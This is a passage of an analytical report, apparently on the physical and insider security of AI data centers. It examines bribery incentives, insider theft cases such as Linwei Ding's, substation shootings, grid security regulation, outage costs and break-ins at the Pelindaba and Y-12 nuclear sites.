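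(1 − p) × B > p × L, or B > L × p / (1 − p).

The table gives the smallest bribe that would tempt each technician if L is worth ten years' pay.

| Chance of getting caught | Technician on $8,000 a year | Technician on $80,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8,900 | $89,000 |
| 50% | $80,000 | $800,000 |
| 90% | $720,000 | $7.2 million |

The tenfold difference in wages makes the necessary bribe ten times as large at the high-wage site. Raising the chance of getting caught from 10% to 90% multiplies the bribe by 81. On these assumptions, a bribe must be about eight times as large at a low-wage site with a 90% chance of getting caught as at a high-wage site with a 10% chance.

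RAND's budget for an SL3 attacker covers every bribe in the table except the largest. SL4 attackers could pay any of them, and the sums are trivial for SL5 attackers. Low wages therefore mainly help criminals and small groups who could not otherwise afford to bribe an insider. Doubling the pay of 100 technicians from $8,000 to $16,000 would cost the operator $800,000 a year and double the minimum bribe. The higher bribe might deter a gang but would make little difference to a state.

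The formula leaves out loyalty, which decided the Tesla case, but it does capture part of how recruiters work. Besides offering money, Kriuchkov put considerable effort into making the risk seem low. He promised that the group's technical staff would hide the worker's part in the intrusion, and said they could even blame it on a colleague. The worker's own estimate of the chance of getting caught is what matters, and a recruiter can lower it without spending anything.

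Prison terms can be short even where the courts work well. Kriuchkov served less than a year, and the Icelandic guard got 15 months. For a well-paid employee, the lost career may be the larger part of L.

### Linwei Ding needed no remote site

Linwei Ding, the software engineer in Thiergart's example, stole from Google under conditions that should have favored the company. His office was in the United States, near a large FBI field office. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2025), lists Google's precautions: guards across the campus, cameras at most entrances, badge readers, escorts for guests and software that watched for suspicious transfers. These precautions did not keep Ding out because, as an employee, he was allowed to be there.

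Ding worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centers. According to the indictment, he began uploading confidential files to a personal account on May 21, 2022, and continued for almost a year. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. Within a month of the first upload, the head of a young Chinese technology company was emailing him about a job as its chief technology officer. The pay was about $14,800 a month, or $178,000 a year, plus a bonus and stock, which is not exceptional for a Silicon Valley engineer. He later founded a company in Shanghai. His motive looks more like ambition than a bribe, so a model based on bribes and wages would not have been much use for predicting what he did.

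In early December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. On three days that month, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office to make him appear to be at work. Ding resigned on December 26. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. It searched his network history only after learning this, and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. The FBI searched his home on January 6, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

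Google called the engineer a junior employee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024).

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quotes an FBI official who called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but let the trade secret counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit. According to the ruling, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US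 judge* (2026), the trial had produced no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Each trade secret count carried a maximum of 10 years in prison. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

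Ding's case shows that a rich company in a well-policed place can miss an insider for a year and a half. Showing that remote sites are no worse would require comparing many sites of both kinds. Ding took documents about chips and software rather than model weights, and most people with access to such documents work far from any data center campus.

### What changes when the workforce is small and local

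A rural campus may be by far the best employer in its area. If technicians earn $80,000 there and could get only $40,000 elsewhere in the county, losing the job would halve their income or force them to move. That raises L and makes them more expensive to bribe. It also means that people who come to hate the job may stay. Kriuchkov told the worker that the group could blame the intrusion on anyone he wanted to "teach a lesson", so he evidently thought a grudge might help persuade the worker when money had not.

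A small hiring pool seems more like a disadvantage. An operator that needs 50 technicians quickly in a county with few qualified people has to be less selective or hire strangers from elsewhere. Either makes it easier for an attacker to get its own candidate hired, which is one of the methods on RAND's list. Local recruits are also more likely to be friends or relatives, which weakens the two-person rule that the draft SL5 standard adds to its vetting tiers. If 1 worker in 100 would take a bribe and two colleagues decide independently, the chance that both would is 1 in 10,000. For two brothers, it might be close to 1 in 100. The case of the colleague who scanned Ding's badge suggests that people readily break security rules as a favor, even in a large company.

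Contractor turnover probably does more harm than either. Someone who will be gone in six months has less to lose by getting fired, and colleagues don't know them well enough to notice a change in behavior. The Tesla worker felt he owed his employer something, but a vendor's technician on a short contract might not feel that way about the AI developer, which may not even be the company that pays them. Developers can reduce this problem by directly employing the people who work closest to the weights. That is expensive, and it doesn't cover the engineers whom equipment makers send to service their machines.

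Weak background records make hiring abroad riskier, though perhaps less than it seems. If a country's court and police records are incomplete or closed to foreign employers, the operator can't rule out even candidates with a long criminal history. But even good records would not have let the employers in the two American cases predict what their workers would do, and a check at hiring can't detect an offer that arrives years later. The Tesla worker had a clean record and was honest, while Ding had been at Google for three years before he uploaded his first file.

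However, a data center needs few permanent staff for its size, so an attacker has fewer people to approach. If each worker has an independent 1% chance of accepting a bribe, the chance that at least one accepts is 26% among 30 people and 95% among 300. These figures apply only if the attacker can ask everyone, so they may overstate the advantage of a small workforce.

In practice, every refusal may lead to a report. Suppose each person approached has a probability q of accepting and r of reporting the offer, and otherwise says no and keeps quiet. The attacker approaches people one after another until someone accepts or reports. With n workers, the chance that an acceptance comes first is

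q / (q + r) × (1 − (1 − q − r)ⁿ).

With q at 1% and r at 5%, the attacker succeeds 14% of the time against 30 workers and 17% of the time against 300. If r is 50%, the attacker succeeds about 2% of the time against either workforce. Persuading people to report offers therefore reduces the attacker's chances far more than keeping the staff small. A real recruiter would do better than these figures suggest by choosing whom to ask. Kriuchkov went to someone he already knew, but that man went to security within days.

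Long tenure should help with reporting, because people who have worked together for years notice when a colleague suddenly has money or starts asking about systems outside his job. But they may also be more reluctant to turn him in. Strangers in a small town stand out mainly when they loiter near the fence. Kriuchkov stayed at a hotel in the nearest city and had a good reason to be there, since he was visiting a friend.

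The Tesla worker could also report the offer safely, because it came from foreign criminals and both his employer and the FBI supported him. At a campus abroad, the recruiter could be the host state's own intelligence service. A local technician who reported that offer would be informing on his government to a foreign company, and his family, still living in the country, could face retaliation.

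## Attacks on US substations and the rule that followed

Ding, the guard in Iceland and Coinbase's support agents were useful because they had access that outsiders lacked, but a saboteur may not need such access. Gunmen have twice disabled large American substations, once on the edge of San Jose, California, a city of about a million people, and once in a North Carolina county of about 100,000. No one has proved that they had inside help in either attack.

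### Metcalf, California, 2013

Early on April 16, 2013, attackers opened fire on Pacific Gas and Electric's (PG&E) Metcalf substation, on the southern edge of San Jose. The shooting lasted nearly 19 minutes, knocked out 17 large transformers and did more than $15 million in damage, according to ASIS's *Utility Attacks* (2014). The attackers also cut AT&T telecommunications lines.

According to Power Magazine's reconstruction, PG&E called 911 at 1:41 a.m. The gunmen had apparently left by 1:50, a minute before the police arrived, and locked gates kept the officers from getting in immediately. A ten-minute response would be good in most rural counties, but it was too slow here, mainly because the call came late. If the shooting began at about 1:31, the attack was half over before anyone phoned the police, and a call at the first shot would have brought officers to the gate midway through it.

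The fence did not delay the gunmen, because they shot from outside it. The police had only as long to respond as the gunmen chose to keep shooting. Better detection would have helped, and so would a solid wall that hid the transformers from view.

PG&E's operators rerouted power and avoided a blackout, apart from brief outages nearby, but the substation was out of service for nearly a month. The company later announced it would spend $100 million over three years on substation security. PG&E and AT&T each offered a $250,000 reward, but no one has been convicted. In 2015 a Department of Homeland Security official said there was some indication that the attacker was an insider, but the government has never published the evidence.

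### Moore County, North Carolina, 2022

On December 3, 2022, gunfire disabled two Duke Energy substations in Moore County. About 45,000 customers lost power for four days, according to The Seven Lakes Insider's *FBI Increases Reward for Power Grid Attacks* (2023). Sheriff Ronnie Fields told reporters the next day that the attack was targeted, according to ABC11's *Targeted attack on Duke Energy power grids in Moore County remains unsolved* (2025).

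The blackout stopped the oxygen concentrator of a resident with lung disease, Karin Zoanelli, and the medical examiner ruled her death a homicide. The FBI published a photograph of a vehicle of interest after a year, but investigators had made no arrests by the fourth anniversary of the attack, according to WSOC TV's *Moore County family seeks justice four years after fatal substation attack* (2026). The county, the FBI, the governor's office and Duke Energy have each offered $25,000 for information leading to an arrest (Sandhills Sentinel, *Sheriff says investigation of 2022 substation attack remains active*). Duke Energy says it has since added monitoring (George, 2025, *Moore County substation shooting attack still unsolved 3 years later*).

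### How much the location mattered

Metcalf is good evidence that remoteness isn't necessary. The attackers chose a site beside a large city, with police ten minutes away, and escaped.

Attackers of rural substations do not always get away. In September 2016, a rifle attack on a small Utah substation left 13,000 rural customers without power for up to eight hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security*. A man later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to eight years in prison. In December 2026, a former Tacoma resident pleaded guilty in federal court to a series of substation attacks in Oregon and Washington and to stealing firearms. He faces up to 20 years in prison, according to *Power Grid Attacker Pleads Guilty, Faces Up to 20 Years* (McClallen, 2026). These cases are too few to compare arrest rates.

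Location probably mattered more for the consequences. San Jose kept its power because the surrounding grid could deliver electricity by other routes. Moore County lost two substations and had no adequate substitute for four days. A campus at the end of one or two transmission lines would be similarly vulnerable, however many guards it employed. The main risk of a remote site is therefore its isolation from the rest of the grid, which an operator can reduce by paying for a second connection along a separate route.

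### CIP-014, requirement by requirement

The Metcalf attack led to the first mandatory federal standard for the physical security of the American grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate electricity transmission, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit that FERC oversees, writes and enforces the reliability standards. In March 2014 FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard. NERC shortened its usual comment and voting periods to meet the deadline, and FERC approved the resulting standard, CIP-014, later that year (FERC, 2014).

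The standard applies to companies that own transmission substations above a certain size, under criteria that NERC (2025) reprinted in a draft revision. Every substation at 500 kilovolts (kV) or higher counts. A substation between 200 and 499 kV counts if it connects to at least three others and its lines have a combined weight over 3,000. Each line of 200 to 299 kV has a weight of 700, and each line of 300 to 499 kV has a weight of 1,300. Five 230 kV lines (3,500) or three 345 kV lines (3,900) therefore exceed 3,000, but four 230 kV lines (2,800) do not.

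Qualifying only requires the owner to do a risk assessment. The later duties apply if that assessment finds a substation whose loss could cause instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading failures across an interconnection, one of the few large synchronized grids that cover the continent. The table lists the original standard's six requirements.

| Requirement | What the owner must do | Timing |
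|---|---|---|
| R1 | Identify its critical substations, and the control centers that operate them | Every 30 months if the last assessment found any, otherwise every 60 |
| R2 | Have an unaffiliated expert in transmission planning verify the assessment | Within 90 days |
| R3 | If another company runs the control center, notify it | Within 7 days |
| R4 | Assess threats to each critical site, considering past attacks on similar sites and official warnings | Before writing the plan |
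| R5 | Write and carry out a security plan, with a timeline and police contacts | Written within 120 days of verification |
| R6 | Have an unaffiliated security expert review the threat assessment and the plan | Within 90 days of the plan |

CIP-014 lets the owner decide how to protect a substation. It does not prescribe a wall, a guard or a maximum response time, and it contains no design basis threat. The outside experts can recommend changes, but the owner may reject them if it records its reasons. This flexibility makes sense because substations differ greatly in size and surroundings, but it allows two owners to comply fully and end up with very different protection.

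### What regulators found, and the 2026 revision

The first audits found few problems. According to the Congressional Research Service, by February 2018 NERC had audited about 45% of the companies with critical substations and over 30% of those that had identified none. The auditors had found 19 cases of noncompliance. They had rated eight as minimal or moderate risk, including two that warranted a fine, and were still reviewing the other 11. The detailed findings are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a typical plan would stop a typical attacker. The Congressional Research Service judged the grid more secure than five years earlier, but not necessarily as secure as the industry's own risk assessments required.

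Twelve days after the Moore County attack, FERC ordered NERC to study whether CIP-014 covered enough substations. NERC reported in April 2023 that it had found no evidence that wider criteria would identify more critical substations. It did find that owners assessed risk inconsistently and that the standard's wording needed tightening.

That answer follows from the standard's purpose, which is to prevent cascading failures. The Moore County blackout was a disaster for residents, but it stayed local and did not destabilize the eastern grid. The standard can therefore work as intended and still leave the protection of such substations to their owners' discretion.

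The revision took more than three years. NERC was on its fourth draft by October 2025, according to its *Project Update With PJM* (2025), and put the new version, CIP-014-4, before its trustees the following June, according to the agenda in its *Board of Trustees Annual Meeting* (2026). FERC approved it on September 10, 2026. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIP-014-4 Approved*, the new version has ten requirements instead of six, a new 1,500-foot proximity rule, and a deadline of October 1, 2028, almost six years after the Moore County attack. The proximity rule is apparently meant to make owners consider neighboring substations together.

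In the meantime, auditors are looking harder at threat assessments and security plans. *2026 CMEP IP Risk Element* (Mejia, 2026), a briefing for Texas utilities, lists both among the compliance priorities for 2026.

### Why a campus's substation usually falls outside the rule

CIP-014 applies to transmission owners, whereas a developer that owns a substation only to feed its own buildings is normally a customer of the grid. Some data center operators have begun building their own substations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). They do this partly to reduce supply chain threats, but it may also remove the transformers from a regulated utility's control.

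Even if the utility keeps the substation, it may be too small for the rule to cover. Under the rule's weighting, two 230 kV lines into a campus total only 1,400. A campus that takes power at 500 kV, or whose substation also passes power on to several others, could meet the criteria. The owner would still have to find that losing the substation threatened the whole interconnection. A campus losing power does not by itself count as such a threat, but the sudden loss of several gigawatts of load might, so the largest sites could eventually become critical by NERC's definition because of the effect their failure would have on the rest of the grid.

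An on-site power plant is generally outside the standard too. In 2014, FERC accepted the standard's omission of generator owners, and the criteria expressly exclude a power plant's collector bus, the equipment that gathers the plant's output before it reaches the grid. If a campus has on-site gas turbines, therefore, no federal physical security standard may cover any part of its power supply.

NERC is starting to treat large data centers as participants in the grid. In August 2026 it proposed separate registrations for owners and operators of "computational load" and raised the size thresholds, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration*. Registered companies answer to NERC, but each standard applies only to the types of company it lists. A registered campus would not have to protect its transformers under CIP-014 unless that standard listed computational load.

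### Critical infrastructure status in the US, the UK and the EU

In the United States, declaring data centers critical infrastructure would change less than the term suggests, though many people who want better protection for them ask governments to do it. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* explains that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates voluntary partnerships and information sharing across 16 designated sectors. Binding security rules come mostly from separate laws for particular sectors, such as the one that gives FERC its power over the grid.

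Analysts disagree on whether data centers are already designated as critical infrastructure. New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats them as designated under National Security Memorandum 22, President Biden's 2024 directive on critical infrastructure. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) holds that they have no designation under the memorandum and that no federal agency is responsible for them. Part of the disagreement is probably about wording, because the memorandum lists sectors, including information technology and communications, and a data center can belong to one of those without being a sector of its own. The Trump administration has also been reconsidering the memorandum, with changes expected in May 2026, according to *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats*, from the Center for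 Strategic and International Studies.

At a House hearing in April 2026, Representative Andy Ogles asked which agency would lead, according to ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral, told the same committee how CISA could work better with owners. Bloomberg Government reported that CISA had been studying how a data center failure might spread to sectors such as health care, but that a partial government shutdown had halted the work. Owners still decided what physical protection their buildings needed, and the administration had given no sign of wanting new requirements.

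Little seems to have changed since. In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was still calling for a designation, in its case for the AI sector as a whole (ARI, 2026). In a November analysis for CSIS, *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, Rajic (2026) urged policymakers to consider protecting the buildings that house data. A 2022 federal law will require critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, but it sets no minimum level of security and doesn't cover the shooting of a transformer.

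The UK government declared data centers critical national infrastructure in September 2024. TechRadar's *The UK data center Critical National Infrastructure* explains that the legal duties were to come from a separate law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. As introduced in November 2025, the bill would regulate data centers with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the center solely for its own use, so any AI campus would qualify. The bill focuses mainly on keeping networks and services running and would not set rules for walling off a substation.

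The EU has had binding rules for longer. Its 2022 NIS2 directive requires companies that provide data center services to manage risks to their systems and the physical environment of those systems. A 2024 implementing regulation adds duties on perimeter protection, access control and supporting utilities such as electricity. But the directive's preamble excludes data centers that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. A developer that builds a campus in the EU for its own training runs might therefore escape the rules, unless it also sells computing from the site. If it rents a hall instead, its landlord is regulated. A companion directive on the physical resilience of critical entities also lists data centers, but it exempts digital infrastructure from most of its duties because NIS2 is supposed to cover it.

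### How long an attack could stop a campus

A short power cut delays a training run only slightly. Hardware fails often, so developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state from which training can resume. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 accelerators, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, or one every 2.8 hours, and still spent over 90% of the time training. If a developer saves a checkpoint every hour, a sudden stop erases half an hour of work on average, plus the time it takes to restart.

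The expense of an outage comes from idle machines. If a campus has 100,000 accelerators and an hour on each is worth $2, an outage costs $200,000 an hour. The table shows the cost of outages of different lengths at that rate.

| Outage | Length | Value of lost machine time |
|---|---|---|
| Work since the last hourly checkpoint | 30 minutes on average | $100,000 |
| As long as Moore County's blackout | 4 days | $19 million |
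| As long as Metcalf's repairs | 30 days | $144 million |
| Waiting for new large transformers | 80 weeks | $2.7 billion |

Backup generators work well for outages of a few hours but poorly for outages of several days. Many data centers keep enough diesel to run them for a day or two. A campus that draws 1 gigawatt would use 96 million kilowatt-hours in four days. At about 0.07 gallons of diesel per kilowatt-hour, that would take 6.7 million gallons, or a tanker truck about every seven minutes. An operator would more likely stop training and power only the cooling and storage. On-site gas turbines avoid the need for diesel deliveries, but the campus then depends on a pipeline and still has its own transformers to protect.

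The last row of the table is based on the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president. The council reported in 2024 that large transformers took 80 to 210 weeks to arrive. *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid* (Parfomak, 2014) reports that high-voltage transformers make up less than 3% of the transformers in American substations but carry 60% to 70% of the country's electricity. *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, identifies the special steel in transformers as a bottleneck that civilian and military computing share.

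Government policy could both ease and worsen the shortage. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) reports that President Trump issued two determinations in April 2026 under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government support domestic manufacturing, and that one of them covers grid equipment. In August he signed an order declaring an emergency over foreign-made equipment for the grid at 69 kV and above, according to Ampyx Cyber's *Bulk-Power System Executive Order 2026*. The order could make a replacement harder to find until American factories can meet demand.

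Still, 80 weeks is a poor estimate of how long a typical attack would stop a campus. An outage would last that long only if the attacker destroyed transformers beyond repair, the site had too few others to carry the load, and neither the owner nor the local utility had a spare. The Metcalf substation lost 17 transformers and was back in service in under a month. An operator can avoid most of the worst-case delay, for a small part of the site's cost, by buying one or two spare transformers during construction and storing them away from the others.

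The harm would also exceed the financial loss if Thiergart is right that a few weeks could decide a race between AI developers. A developer with several campuses could move its most important training run to another one, as long as it keeps checkpoints there. But each extra copy of the weights gives thieves another place to steal them from, so protecting against sabotage this way makes theft somewhat easier.

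### Gladstone AI's claim about cheap attacks

The best-known warning about sabotage comes from *America's Superintelligence Project*, an April 2025 report by the US consultancy Gladstone AI. It describes an attack that could cost as little as $20,000 and disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. Gladstone AI interviewed people who had worked in special forces, intelligence and data centers, and withheld the details of the attack method. It argued that many critical components come mostly from China and have long waiting lists, so replacement parts might take months to arrive.

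An attack can plausibly be cheap. The Metcalf attack caused $15 million in damage, and nothing in the public accounts suggests it was expensive to carry out.

Gladstone AI's estimate of a six-month to one-year outage is much less certain. Of the two substation attacks with the greatest effect, one cut power for four days and the other required a month of repairs. Equipment shortages make a longer outage possible, and the National Academy of Sciences, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, concluded in 2017 that some physical attacks could disrupt the grid for "weeks or months". Gladstone AI acted responsibly in withholding the attack method, but outsiders therefore cannot check it, and the interviewees may have had an unusually exposed site in mind. The estimate is an expert opinion about what could happen and is not based on a known case. It is plausible for a campus with a single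 substation and no spare equipment, but probably too pessimistic for one that has prepared.

### Sabotage of power and fiber in 2025 and 2026

Apart from the military strikes in the Gulf, no well-documented attack from 2025 or 2026 seems to have shut down an AI campus through its power or fiber connections. Attacks on shared networks show how a campus could be disrupted. In June 2025, vandals in Los Angeles cut Charter Communications' fiber-optic cables and disconnected about 50,000 customers. The company thought the vandals were looking for copper, which fiber doesn't contain.

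Two arson attacks in Berlin had political motives. In September 2025 arsonists burned power lines in the southeast of the city and cut power to about 50,000 customers, some for more than two days. An anonymous letter named the technology companies of the Adlershof science park as the target. In January 2026 a fire on a cable bridge cut power to about 45,000 households in the southwest, some for more than four days in freezing weather. A far-left group claimed responsibility and complained about AI's energy use. Both attacks happened in a capital city with plenty of police, and most of the victims had nothing to do with AI.

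Americans' anger about data centers has also turned violent. Bloomberg Government reported that in the spring of 2026 someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a data center. A person with that grievance and a rifle could also attack a substation and, unlike a foreign agent, may already live near the campus.

At a campus that mainly trains models, cutting the fiber would do less harm than cutting the power. A training run confined to one campus can usually continue without the outside connection, though its engineers may be unable to monitor it. A campus that answers users' requests would immediately stop doing so unless it had a second fiber route, and in a remote county both routes may follow the same road.

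## Break-ins at two guarded nuclear sites

A data center campus with its own guards may still need good local police. Nuclear sites have had their own fences, cameras and armed guards for decades, yet intruders got deep into the Pelindaba research center in South Africa in 2007, and in 2012 three people reached the wall of a uranium store at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee.

### Pelindaba, South Africa, 2007

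South Africa's apartheid government ran a secret nuclear weapons program at Pelindaba, half an hour's drive west of Pretoria. The country later dismantled its six bombs and kept their uranium in a basement vault there. The vault held about 485 pounds, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organization. A 6.8-mile electrified fence surrounds the site.

Shortly after midnight on November 8, 2007, four armed men cut through the fence, disabled some of the alarms and walked three-quarters of a mile to the emergency control center, which monitors the site's alarms. Anton Gerber, a senior emergency officer at the site, happened to be there, keeping his fiancée company on her shift. He called security and fought the men until one of them shot him in the chest. The attackers then fled. A second armed group had cut through the fence elsewhere and fired at a guard,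 but left without getting far.

The four men spent 45 minutes inside the fence without the security force confronting them, according to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Terrorism*. CBS News' *Nuke Facility Raid An Inside Job?* describes a phone log showing that security arrived 24 minutes after Gerber called, although its office was three minutes away. Rob Adam, the head of the state company that runs Pelindaba, said the response took "a couple of minutes" but could not give an exact figure.

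Security had missed its best chance to stop the intruders before Gerber called. A camera at the fence recorded the men, but the guards who should have been watching the screens did not report them. The three-quarter-mile walk to the control center takes about 15 minutes, so a prompt report could have brought guards there before the intruders arrived. Instead, the site depended on luck, because Gerber's fiancée was filling in that night for a supervisor who used a wheelchair and had wanted to go to a party.

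The intruders probably had inside help. They knew how to disable the alarms, and they found a hidden latch that released a ladder from a fire truck. The latch helped convince William Tobey, then a senior US nuclear security official, that insiders were involved. A private investigator reached the same conclusion in a confidential 98-page report for Pelindaba's operator, and also concluded that the men were probably after the uranium. Several people described the report to the Center for Public Integrity. But a former employee could also have known about the latch, and no one has publicly identified an insider.

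South African officials called the raid a burglary. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, found no evidence that sensitive nuclear areas had been under threat, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA concludes lessons of Pelindaba break-in*. However, IAEA rules required the South African government to clear that statement.

The operator suspended a manager and fired two guards who should have been watching the cameras. Eight years later, prosecutors had charged no one. Police never questioned the private investigator's suspects, and Gerber said investigators waited ten months to talk to him.

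Al Jazeera's *Spy Cables* (2015) offers another explanation, based on leaked papers from South Africa's intelligence service. A secret 2009 briefing said the service suspected that the break-ins were meant to help a Chinese project overtake South Africa's work on a new type of reactor. If that is right, Pelindaba is the closest known precedent for a state sending armed men to steal technology from a guarded site, which is one of the attacks that RAND lists against model weights. But the published passages contain little evidence for this beyond China's project starting later and pulling ahead. Accounts also conflict on whether the men kept a laptop they took, since the operator said they had stolen a computer, while a South African diplomat told CBS News that they had left it behind.

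The United States later paid $8 million toward better security at Pelindaba, and the operator spent another $1.4 million on a new fence and a stronger control center. The South African government refused to buy security software that the United States suggested, because it feared the Americans could have built in hidden access. A host state might object to a foreign developer's security equipment for the same reason. When a reporter visited in 2014, a fingerprint scanner at the entrance was not working, and guards waved him through on two separate days.

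### Y-12, Tennessee, 2012

Y-12, at Oak Ridge near Knoxville, processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. Early on July 28, 2012, three peace activists cut through three fences and defaced the wall of the building that stores the site's highly enriched uranium. Oak Ridge Today (2012) names them as Greg Boertje-Obed, Michael Walli and Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun.

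The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) gives the official account of what went wrong. The guards knew immediately that several alarms had gone off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. One officer checked the fence with a movable camera and missed the activists, who were in the picture. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards heard hammering on the wall and assumed it was a maintenance crew, since crews often turned up at night without warning.

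The first officer to arrive stayed in his vehicle to take a phone call, and noticed the activists only when they walked up to surrender. He did not draw his weapon, and he let them wander around and take things out of their backpacks. The activists never got into the building, and nothing suggests that they could have. If they had carried explosives, though, they might have done serious damage before anyone stopped them.

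A fixed camera covering the place where the activists got in had been broken for about six months. Another detection feature, which would probably have revealed them as soon as they entered the security zone, was out of order too. Nobody knew for how long, because the staff tested only whether it was sending a signal. The Energy Department required repairs to critical equipment to begin within 24 hours, but Y-12 had put its cameras in a lower category. Guards often learned that a device was broken only when they tried to use it.

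One contractor ran the alarms and cameras, and another employed the guards. To save money, the guard contractor had stopped nightly patrols inside the site and reduced others. Federal officials knew about the repair backlog but believed they could not order the contractor to fix it as long as guards were covering for the broken devices. Their positive quarterly reports relied on the contractors' self-assessments. A department review in May 2012 had found that Y-12 was very likely to detect intruders. The alarms did go off, but the review had not looked at how the guards would respond.

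### Why nearby guards did not help

Both sites had guards within minutes of the intruders. Under the interruption formula, having guards nearby does not raise the chance of interrupting an intruder if nobody reports the intruder or believes the alarm. Being farther from the nearest police station would have made no difference on either night.

False alarms help explain why trained people ignore real ones. Suppose a long fence produces ten false alarms a night and a real intruder comes once in ten years. The guards get about 36,500 false alarms for each real one, and a guard who silences every alarm without looking is right more than 99.99% of the time. After the break-in, Y-12 took steps to reduce its false alarms. Unannounced tests also help. If someone tests the fence once a month, a person causes about one alarm in 300, and a guard who ignores that alarm is told about the mistake the next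 morning.

Remoteness can still make such failures more likely. A camera technician may need a day to reach a distant site, and a small county may have few people who want to watch screens all night. An operator can deal with both problems by keeping spare cameras and offering higher wages, but it has to notice them first. Managers at Y-12 received a daily list of broken equipment but didn't work out what the failures meant in combination.

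### How the United States regulates nuclear guards

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors in the United States, has two design basis threats, one for sabotage and one for theft of nuclear material. The public text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die. They may have automatic weapons and explosives, attack in several groups, and have help from an insider who gives them information, disables alarms or joins the attack. The text also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattacks but, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations*, not attacks from the air. The raid on Pelindaba, with two armed groups and probably an insider, roughly fits the attack the text describes.

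The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts* does not require owners to design a plant to withstand an attack by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". A plant's guards must be able to stop a trained squad, but the government is responsible for defending against another country's forces.

The Energy Department, which owns Y-12, writes its own design basis threat and keeps it classified. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the department took almost two years to update it, according to *Nuclear Security*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. The department approved a newer version in September 2020 (Hojnacke 2021, *Office of Security Policy Update*).

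Protection is graded by how bad a successful attack would be. Spent fuel in sealed casks needs less protection than a running reactor. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2005) described a paramilitary force with automatic weapons at Energy Department sites that had weapons-grade material.

Personnel reliability programs guard against insider threats. Before people can enter a reactor site unescorted, the owner checks their identity, criminal record and credit history. Once they have access, the owner tests them for drugs and alcohol, and supervisors watch for changes in behavior.

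In June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed relaxing many of these rules. President Trump had ordered the commission in May 2025 to reduce unnecessary burdens. The table compares some of the proposed changes with the current requirements.

| Subject | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Armed responders | At least ten | The owner sets the number and may use police or other outside forces, but needs the NRC's approval to rely on them alone |
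| Tactical drills | Four a year | Two a year |
| Each guard's part in a full mock attack | Once a year | Once every three years |
| Clear strip along the fence | Required | Optional |
| Credit checks on existing staff | Repeated | Dropped |
| Audits of contractors' vetting | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |

In late October 2026, the NRC finalized its first major change to reactor rules under the president's order, according to *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (Hale, 2026). That change concerned licensing, so the security rules were still only a proposal.

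In *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, Ho Nieh, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), argued that the existing rules reflect the threats and technology of the past. Edwin Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objects that police have other duties that could delay them, and less training and equipment for fighting terrorists. His objection is especially strong for a rural site, where deputies who could arrive in 30 minutes on a quiet shift may take an hour on a busy one.

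The NRC apparently doesn't expect many owners to replace their guards with police. To keep ten people on duty around the clock, a plant needs at least 42 guards working 40 hours a week, or about 50 after allowing for vacations and training. At a hypothetical $100,000 each, 50 guards would cost $5 million a year. The NRC estimates that the whole proposal, including the changes to drug testing, would save $45 million to $52 million a year. That is about $1 million for each of the country's 50 or so nuclear plants, far less than an owner would save by dismissing all its guards.

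### Mock attacks and who runs them

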